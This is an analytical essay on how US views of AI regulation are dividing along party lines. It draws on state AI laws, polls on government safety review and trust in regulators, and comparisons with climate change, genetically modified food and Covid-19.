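Idaho's 2019 law on software that assesses defendants before trial shows that support for a remedy can depend on how the problem is defined. Supporters, led by Republican Representative Chaney, first argued that the software could be racially biased, and their bill required proof that it was not. Opponents denied that it was biased, and the bill narrowly passed committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement and focused on transparency, arguing that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box." The Republican-dominated legislature passed that version unanimously.

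In Illinois, partisan disagreement over AI in hiring depended on the policy tool. A 2019 law, passed with support from both parties, required employers to tell job applicants if AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, legislators proposed that companies relying only on AI to choose whom to interview in person should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The proposal had no enforcement provisions, and Republican Representative Wheeler defended it as a minimal burden on business. It passed, but a small group of Republicans voted against it.

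Two Colorado laws on AI drew very different witnesses and different levels of Republican support. The first, a 2021 bill against discrimination in insurers' use of AI, passed on a party-line vote. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. The second, a 2022 bill, paused purchases of facial recognition systems by police and public schools. Six academics testified, all in favor, and there were only two opponents. This bill restricted AI more tightly than the insurance bill but won more Republican votes, including from some of the insurance bill's vocal critics.

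That second bill also avoided a purely partisan policy area by combining policing with education. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping," or looking for the policy area where a proposal will meet the least resistance. Supporters of Idaho's bill did something similar by presenting it as a bill about government use of AI rather than criminal justice.

It also helped early AI bills that some established businesses wanted regulation. The American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, helped draft the Idaho bill because the software threatened its members' business. AI developers, by contrast, had little experience lobbying state legislatures.

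### Why the opportunity narrowed

*How New Issues Become Polarized* attributes the decline of bipartisan lawmaking to legislators connecting AI with issues already associated with one party, such as racial justice, to better-organized lobbying by developers, and to stronger proposals. The stronger proposals exposed what the researchers call a "pseudo-consensus." Democrats may have accepted rules on notice and consent as a first step toward regulation, while Republicans accepted them because they cost little and might prevent stricter ones.

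This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence about the early laws. The survey and the case studies end in 2022, so the claim that cooperation declined relies on later polls and federal events. The researchers studied only bills that became law, and would have missed any that failed because of partisan conflict. The two Colorado bills differed in their witnesses, subject and policy tool, so it is hard to say which difference won over Republicans.

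The public may not continue to see academics as neutral either. In an October 2025 survey, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party. It had found a similar pattern in 2022, so this division is not new.

Some of the recent conflict is within the Republican Party. Politico reported that the Trump administration told Republican legislators in Utah that it categorically opposed an AI safety bill by one of their members, Doug Fiefia. The bill included transparency requirements, the kind of rule that both parties had supported in Idaho. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to override state laws, but his own AI "bill of rights" failed.

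### Remedies with support in both parties

Voters have remained less divided by party than legislators over government review of advanced AI. The June 2026 poll in which majorities of both parties favored a formal review before release also included several other questions about review. The table uses the party breakdowns in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), from a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11.

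| What people supported or preferred | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing for national security risks, which the federal government has been arranging with AI companies | 56% | 65% | −9 |
| A formal safety review that White House officials are considering | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Safety standards led by the government, not by companies | 67% | 61% | 6 |
| Required review, not voluntary review | 70% | 62% | 8 |
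| A formal review process, not light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| A focus on safety review, not on AI's opportunities | 74% | 62% | 12 |

Most people in both parties supported review on every question. Republican support stayed between 61% and 66%, while Democratic support ranged from 56% to 76%. The margin of error for each gap is about 9 or 10 points, so the −9-point gap on government testing could be due to chance. But the 20-point range among Democrats is too wide to be due to chance, especially as the same people answered every question.

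Democrats were least supportive on the two questions that described something the current government was already doing or considering. They may have been reacting to Trump's administration rather than to safety testing. But those two questions also warned that review could give the government too much influence or control, while the others asked people to choose between two approaches. To be sure of the reason, a pollster would have to ask the same question with and without the mention of the administration.

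Few people in either party want to leave AI safety to AI companies. In a December 2025 poll for Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, 8% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety," according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). About three-quarters of Republicans and a slightly larger share of Democrats thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. In May 2026, only 13% of Trump's 2024 voters told Politico that the federal government should stay out of regulating AI.

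Congress has fought repeatedly over federal preemption of state AI laws, but voters don't divide clearly by party over which level of government should regulate. In Politico's poll, 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters preferred the federal government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the opposite in February and March, with 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanting the federal government to take the lead. In each party, 15% chose the states, and a third of all adults weren't sure.

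### Where the parties disagree

Republicans and Democrats divide most clearly over which regulators to trust. In March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, a gap of 18 points. Trust in the European Union was reversed, at 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats, a gap of 21 points. Less than three months later, Pew found that the parties were equally concerned about AI in daily life.

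Republicans have long been more suspicious of federal regulation than Democrats, so their greater trust in the federal government to regulate AI probably reflects who was president. A January 2026 poll supports this. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63% of voters had little confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, but 57% of MAGA supporters and 52% of people who called themselves very conservative were confident. If a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, the gap could reverse even if no one's views on AI change.

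Trust in the government also makes it harder to interpret polls on whether the government has done enough about AI. In the summer of 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that it had done "too little" to regulate AI. That 22-point gap is more than four times the gap on AI's overall impact in the same survey, so the two groups differ on the response even though they differ little on the danger. But a Democrat who says "too little" may be criticizing Trump as well as asking for more rules. Republicans show no sign of turning against regulation, since the share of them saying "too little" was 53% in the spring, though the increase since then is small enough to be due to chance.

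Competition with China divides people more directly because some voters refuse to slow AI development if that could let China get ahead. In Politico's May poll, 54% of Trump voters who did not identify as MAGA put safe, well-regulated AI first, even if China developed the technology faster. MAGA supporters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing speed, even if it meant fewer safeguards. Caution was more popular in the December 2025 Fox News poll, where 8 in 10 voters chose it, perhaps partly because Fox mentioned staying ahead of China as a reason for speed but did not say that caution might let China get ahead.

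By September 2026, the conflict between safety and competition was more obvious. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes another Politico poll, in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce the risk. Trump's voters were particularly likely to place a high priority on keeping America's lead.

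AP-NORC found a similar contrast later that month. The Los Angeles Times reported that the parties differed over the environment, growth and foreign competition, but mostly agreed that the government should protect workers and keep AI under human control. Agreement on these goals doesn't settle how to achieve them, since "human control" could mean a voluntary test or a complete halt. The same was true of the careful management that nearly all the state legislators had wanted.

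People can give a problem a low priority without doubting that it exists. Lauderdale and Blumenau, in *Polarization over the priority of political problems*, distinguish between disagreements about how bad a problem is, how common it is and whether the government can solve it. A Republican who gives AI's environmental effects a low priority could think they are mild, uncommon or beyond the government's ability to solve, and we can't tell which from the answer to AP-NORC's question.

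In a 2025 AP-NORC poll described in EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, the parties were 13 points apart on AI's environmental effects, the smallest gap for any industry in the poll. When Annenberg asked in the summer of 2026 whether AI would have a negative effect on the environment, the gap was 21 points. The questions were too different to show a trend, but AI's environmental effects are the part of the AI debate most closely connected to climate change, so Republicans may already associate them with remedies they dislike.

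Some Democratic proposals also resemble the remedies that conservatives rejected on climate. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced a bill to halt construction of AI infrastructure until the government could require reviews of AI products. It would also give the public half ownership of the country's largest AI companies, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram. A Republican who supports safety testing could easily object to public ownership. If voters came to see testing and public ownership as a package, support for testing might fall.

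### Whether the division has reached beliefs about risk

Solution aversion does not explain the fall in Republican concern very well. Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced federal regulation of AI, and the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell by 4 points in Pew's next survey, as the theory predicts. But few voters are likely to have known about the order, and Democrats' concern did not rise, although solution attraction predicts that it would. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left Republicans with less regulation to fear and so less reason to deny the danger, yet their concern was another 5 points lower that June.

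Most Republicans also support the remedies for AI risk that politicians have discussed most often. In Campbell and Kay's experiment, Republicans doubted warming when they opposed the proposed remedy. A Republican who wants the government to review AI models has no such reason to doubt that the models are dangerous.

Among Democrats, distrust of the government may have raised concern about AI more than solution attraction did. AI probably seems more dangerous to people who think nobody competent is controlling it, and in March 2025, 56% of Democrats had little or no trust in the United States to regulate it. Democrats' concern rose that year and the next. The timing fits this explanation, but no one has tested it, and Democrats who distrusted Trump's government may simply have disliked a technology he was promoting.

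A slowdown is more likely than safety testing to provoke solution aversion, because many Republicans oppose falling behind China. The idea became prominent in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. That month, polls found partisan gaps of 22 points on whether AI was developing too fast and 24 points on whether its risks were very serious.

The question about speed partly measures support for the remedy, because calling development "too fast" comes close to asking for a slowdown. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told the Associated Press she worried that people would overuse AI and become lazy, but said the speed "doesn't really bother me." The question about serious risks measures belief about danger more directly. Republicans may have expressed less concern about those risks because they disliked the idea of slowing down. They may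 also have been following Trump, who was attacking both the slowdown and the warnings that month.

Support for regulation is still only loosely connected to the belief that AI is dangerous. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 83% of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had done too little to regulate it, but so did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. Many Americans in Politico's September poll thought AI might destroy humanity but were unwilling to let China get ahead.

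Pollsters could test for solution aversion by changing the order of their questions. A randomly chosen half of the sample would read about a mandatory slowdown, with no politician's name attached, before rating how serious AI's risks are. The other half would rate the risks first. Solution aversion should lead Republicans who read about the slowdown first to rate the risks as less serious, and solution attraction should lead Democrats who read about it first to rate them as more serious. A sample of about 1,550 people, split equally between Democrats and Republicans, would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect in each party.

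## Explanations outside the five drivers

The change in concern about AI may have been caused mostly by things other than AI. Trump replaced Biden as president between Pew's 2024 and 2025 surveys, and Democrats and Republicans also differ in education, jobs and views on the economy. Any of these could produce a partisan gap in concern even if no politician, company or broadcaster had mentioned AI's dangers.

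### The party in the White House

Many Americans judge how the country is doing partly by who is running it. When a Republican wins the presidency, Republicans quickly become more positive about the economy and Democrats more negative, before any new policy has had time to work. Views of AI risk could shift in the same way, because the government promotes AI and is supposed to keep it safe. Unlike in the elite-cue model, people would only need to know who was president, not what he thought of AI.

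In all six of Pew's yearly surveys, the party out of the White House was more concerned about AI, though by only one point in 2025. But the surveys span just one change of president, so anything else that changed around the end of 2024 would explain the pattern equally well.

Other polls from before and after the change show a similar reversal. In May 2024, Elon University's research center Imagining the Digital Future (2024) reported that 49% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats expected AI to hurt that year's election. Two years later, Axios reported that 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans in the Axios Harris poll expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. The 2024 answers may reflect views of elections more than views of AI, because many Republicans had distrusted elections since 2020.

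Who is president does not explain why Democrats' concern rose while Biden was in office, which probably had more to do with ChatGPT. It also does not easily explain the 5-point rise among Democrats between 2025 and 2026, when the president had not changed. If people were only reacting to who was in office, most of the effect should have appeared within months of the election.

If trust in the government drove concern about AI, the parties should have differed in June 2025, because the Pew Research Center had found a wide partisan gap in trust that spring. Instead, they were equally concerned. Kahan's 2017 observation also fits this explanation poorly, since conservatives were slightly more concerned about AI even though Trump was president. However, Kahan may have collected his data before Trump took office, and few people then thought of AI as government-backed.

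Covid-19 vaccines are a partial precedent. In the summer of 2020, many Democrats feared that Trump would rush a vaccine out before the election, and they became less willing to take one. Their willingness rose sharply after he lost, while Republicans' changed much less. But the first successful trial results came out within days of the election result, so Democrats had another reason to change their minds besides the new president.

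The presidency has changed parties five times since Kyoto, and Democrats have remained more worried about climate change than Republicans throughout. The next chance to see whether AI is different will be in January 2029, if a Democrat wins the 2028 election. The most informative case would be a Democratic president who kept warning about AI. Democrats should then become less worried if their worry depends on which party holds the presidency, but stay worried if they follow their leaders' cues.

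### Education and work

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to have a college degree and an office job, so they are more likely to use AI at work. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, measured the difference using a large Gallup panel of workers. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in their jobs.

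An earlier version of the paper by Bloom and Makridis compares 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65, surveyed in 2024 and 2025. It assigns independents to the party they last named and leaves out people who had only ever called themselves independent. The table shows how the partisan gap in frequent AI use (at least a few times a week) changes when the paper compares people with similar backgrounds.

| What the comparison adjusts for, besides the survey date | Partisan gap in frequent use (points) |
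|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4.8 |
| Education | 0.8 |
| Occupation | 1.6 |
| Industry | 2.3 |
| Education, occupation, industry and personal characteristics | −2.1 |

The effect of education is easy to check. In this sample, 57% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans had a college degree. Graduates were about 16 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than people who had never attended college.

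1. The 27-point difference in degrees, multiplied by 16.2 points, adds 4.4 points to the gap.
2. Fewer Democrats than Republicans had some college education without a degree (23% against 30%). That group was 5.3 points more likely to use AI frequently than people with no college, so this difference takes off 0.4 points.
3. Education therefore accounts for 4.0 of the 4.8 points, which leaves 0.8, too little to distinguish from zero.

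Among people with similar jobs and backgrounds, Democrats were slightly less likely than Republicans to use AI frequently.

However, someone may use AI every day because an employer expects it and still fear where it is heading. In Annenberg's summer survey, frequent users were 25 points less negative about AI than non-users. If use caused that whole gap, Democrats' 5-point higher rate of use would make them about 1 point less negative than Republicans, but they were 5 points more negative.

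Jobs could affect opinion in another way, if people fear losing work that AI can do. Bloom and Makridis scored occupations by how many of their tasks people could do at least twice as fast with a language model. Democrats' occupations scored slightly higher, at 0.459 against 0.433 in late 2025. Brookings, a Washington think tank, applied a similar method to counties and found that those with more office and information work were more exposed to AI. It cautions that the pattern reflects where people work and what skills they have, rather than their ideology.

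In 2025, 14.1% of Democratic workers and 13.1% of Republican workers thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference small enough to be chance. By early 2026, the parties differed by 4.2 points. Party differences in education and occupation can't explain this change by themselves, because they don't shift much in a few months.

The same objection applies to Pew's figures, because Democrats already had more graduates in 2023, when they were 13 points less concerned about AI than Republicans. Education could still have contributed if AI became more threatening to office workers over the next three years. But then graduates in both parties should have grown more worried, which a pollster could check by comparing Democrats and Republicans with the same level of education.

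### Existing economic divisions

AI may make some people richer and put others out of work, and the parties already disagree about how far the government should protect people from such losses. Voters could apply their existing views on business, taxes and welfare to AI without cues from politicians.

In November 2023, the political scientists Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI. The questions included whether AI would help workers or replace them, and whether it would raise or lower wages and prices. Their study, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, uses latent class analysis to group people by the pattern of their answers rather than by age or party.

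*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) describes four groups. "Complementers" thought AI would make workers more capable, "Substituters" thought it would replace them, "Skeptics" doubted its promised effects, and "Uncertains" did not know what to expect. Substituters were more likely to support heavy regulation of AI, taxes on automation and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining.

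The study concludes that these beliefs were already "polarizing voters along existing partisan lines". Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, takes this to mean that AI will become part of existing political debates.

Even if that is right, we can't use it to predict which party will worry more. Substituters' preferences do not fit neatly into either party's program, since Republicans are keener on limiting immigration and Democrats on taxing and regulating companies. The survey also took place when Republicans were the more concerned party in Pew's data. If existing economic divisions determined how worried people were, it is hard to see why the more worried party changed within two years, when the parties had not swapped economic programs.

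Trade is a useful comparison because the parties switched sides on that issue too. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, by Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, compares trade with AI because both can lower prices and create jobs but also eliminate some existing ones. Republican voters generally favored free trade agreements until 2015 and 2016, when Trump campaigned against the agreements and many of these voters turned against them. A leader could change which side his party's voters took even though trade was already a familiar economic issue.

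In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) test this more directly with a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They measured ideology with three questions on income equality, public or private ownership, and the government's responsibilities. Ideology had no clear effect on support for regulating AI, though people with left-wing answers should have been more supportive if AI had become part of the usual argument between left and right over the economy. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation.

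They also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in three ways: whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology companies wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. The researchers had predicted that left-leaning people would more strongly prefer government rules over company rules, but the difference was modest.

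There could be a divide in the United States that these results don't show, because most of them combine all seven countries. Americans were about 14% of the sample. If left-wing Americans were half a point more supportive of regulation than right-wing Americans on the seven-point scale, and ideology made no difference elsewhere, the difference in the combined sample would be only 0.07 points. Economic ideology and support for regulation are also imperfect stand-ins for party and worry. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that views on AI simply follow from views on the economy.

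In *AIPolitics 18*, the political scientist Kyle Saunders argues that AI divides politicians, donors and policy experts within both parties. He puts Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley on the side critical of AI, and the Democratic donor Reid Hoffman and the Republican donor Peter Thiel on the other. He does not claim that voters have divided in the same way. In *AIPolitics 19*, he replies to the economist Arnold Kling and agrees with him that most voters are treating AI as part of the existing party conflict.

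Saunders suggests that the issue could become more important to Democrats because AI threatens the value of a college degree, which for many of them is part of their identity. It could become more important to Republicans because of grievances over who pays for data centers and the electricity they use. He expects Democrats' hostility to last longer, because a dispute over electricity bills is easier to settle than a threat to someone's identity.

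The evidence for the argument about degrees is mixed. Saunders notes that older, white Democrats are driving the party's negative views of AI, while younger Democrats, whose degrees are arguably most at risk, are slightly more favorable. He also thinks some of Democrats' hostility comes from dislike of AI's owners and Trump's advisers. He saw the backlash against data centers as stronger in rural, Republican places, but Democrats were more opposed than Republicans in every national survey that compared the two parties in summer 2026.

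Saunders says he will have been wrong to see a new political division if either of two possible triggers for a wider backlash happens and voters do not divide over AI within an election or two. One trigger, which he takes from the political scientist Andy Hall, is a rise in unemployment of about two percentage points that people clearly blame on AI. The other is a growing revolt against data centers. That has arguably happened already, so the 2028 election should be a fair test.

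His earlier research with Alan Abramowitz raises the possibility that people choose a party that suits their views rather than adopt their party's views. If, out of every 100 supporters of each party in 2023, 10 concerned Republicans had become Democrats and 10 unconcerned Democrats had become Republicans, the shares who were mainly concerned would be 56% and 49%, exactly as Pew found in 2026. But this would require every switch to match the person's view of AI. Since few voters consider AI their most important issue, party switching probably accounts for only a small part of the change.

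Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show how much their beliefs change. Magistro plans to track the four belief groups, according to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace*. YouGov will survey 2,000 people in each of four waves over 18 months, and the project will examine whether beliefs change differently in each party. If each wave includes about 800 supporters of each party, a change of less than about 7 points in the partisan gap between two waves could easily be due to chance, even before accounting for weighting.

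### Genetically modified food and Covid-19

Climate change had all five drivers at once, so it can't show which of them were enough to divide the parties. Genetically modified food and Covid-19 had different combinations.

Seed and food companies had much to lose from rules on genetically modified food. In 2012, California voters narrowly rejected a measure to require labels on it, after opponents, mostly large companies, spent about $45 million, roughly five times as much as supporters. In 2016, Congress passed a national labeling law that overrode a stricter one in Vermont, much as AI companies now want a federal law to override state rules. Members of both parties voted for the labeling law, and President Obama signed it.

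Genetically modified food did not divide voters by party. In a 2016 Pew survey, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats thought it was worse for people's health than other food. Critics used populist language about the seed company Monsanto, but they came from both the left and the right. National party leaders did not regularly campaign on the issue, and most voters had no reason to see it as Democratic or Republican.

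Covid-19 divided the parties within weeks. Trump repeatedly played down the virus in February and early March 2020, while leading Democrats accused him of doing too little. In a Pew survey in mid-March, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to the health of the U.S. population, a gap of 26 points. By July, the figures were 85% and 46%, a gap of 39 points. A gap of that size on climate change took well over a decade to develop.

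The table compares the three issues. Whether a driver was present is partly a matter of judgment.

| | Climate change | Genetically modified food | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders took opposite sides | Yes | No | Yes |
| An industry had concentrated stakes | Yes | Yes | Many businesses, but no single industry |
| Partisan media gave conflicting accounts | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Main target of populist attacks | Scientists and officials | Seed companies | Health officials |
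| A party owned the issue beforehand | Democrats | Neither | Neither |
| Partisan gap in belief about the danger | 54 points on whether effects have begun (2026) | 1 point (2016) | 39 points (July 2020) |

Genetically modified food is evidence that industry money and populist anger aren't enough to divide voters by party. Covid-19 is evidence that voters can divide by party without a long industry campaign or a party that already owns the issue. Party leaders took opposite sides and partisan media gave conflicting accounts on climate change and Covid-19, which divided voters, but not on genetically modified food, which didn't. Those two drivers together therefore look closest to sufficient, though these three cases can't separate their effects.

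Covid-19 could also have divided people without any cues. The virus struck New York and other Democratic cities first, so Democrats initially had more reason to worry. Governments soon closed businesses and schools, which may have led people who disliked those measures to doubt the danger, as solution aversion predicts. AI has had neither a visible disaster concentrated in Democratic areas nor a remedy that disrupted daily life.

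Canada is a better comparison because it faced the same virus and imposed similar restrictions. Merkley and other researchers found that, in the first months of the pandemic, none of the Canadian members of parliament they studied played down the danger, and supporters of different parties took it about equally seriously. Canadian voters are less divided in general, so the comparison is imperfect, but it strengthens the case that disagreement among politicians mattered in the United States.

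Even on Covid-19, Trump could not always persuade his own voters. His administration had funded the development of vaccines, and he wanted credit for them. When he recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of the crowd booed. Many Republicans had by then heard for more than a year that officials exaggerated the danger of the virus, and they remained less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated. Trump may have similar trouble reassuring Republicans who already distrust AI companies.
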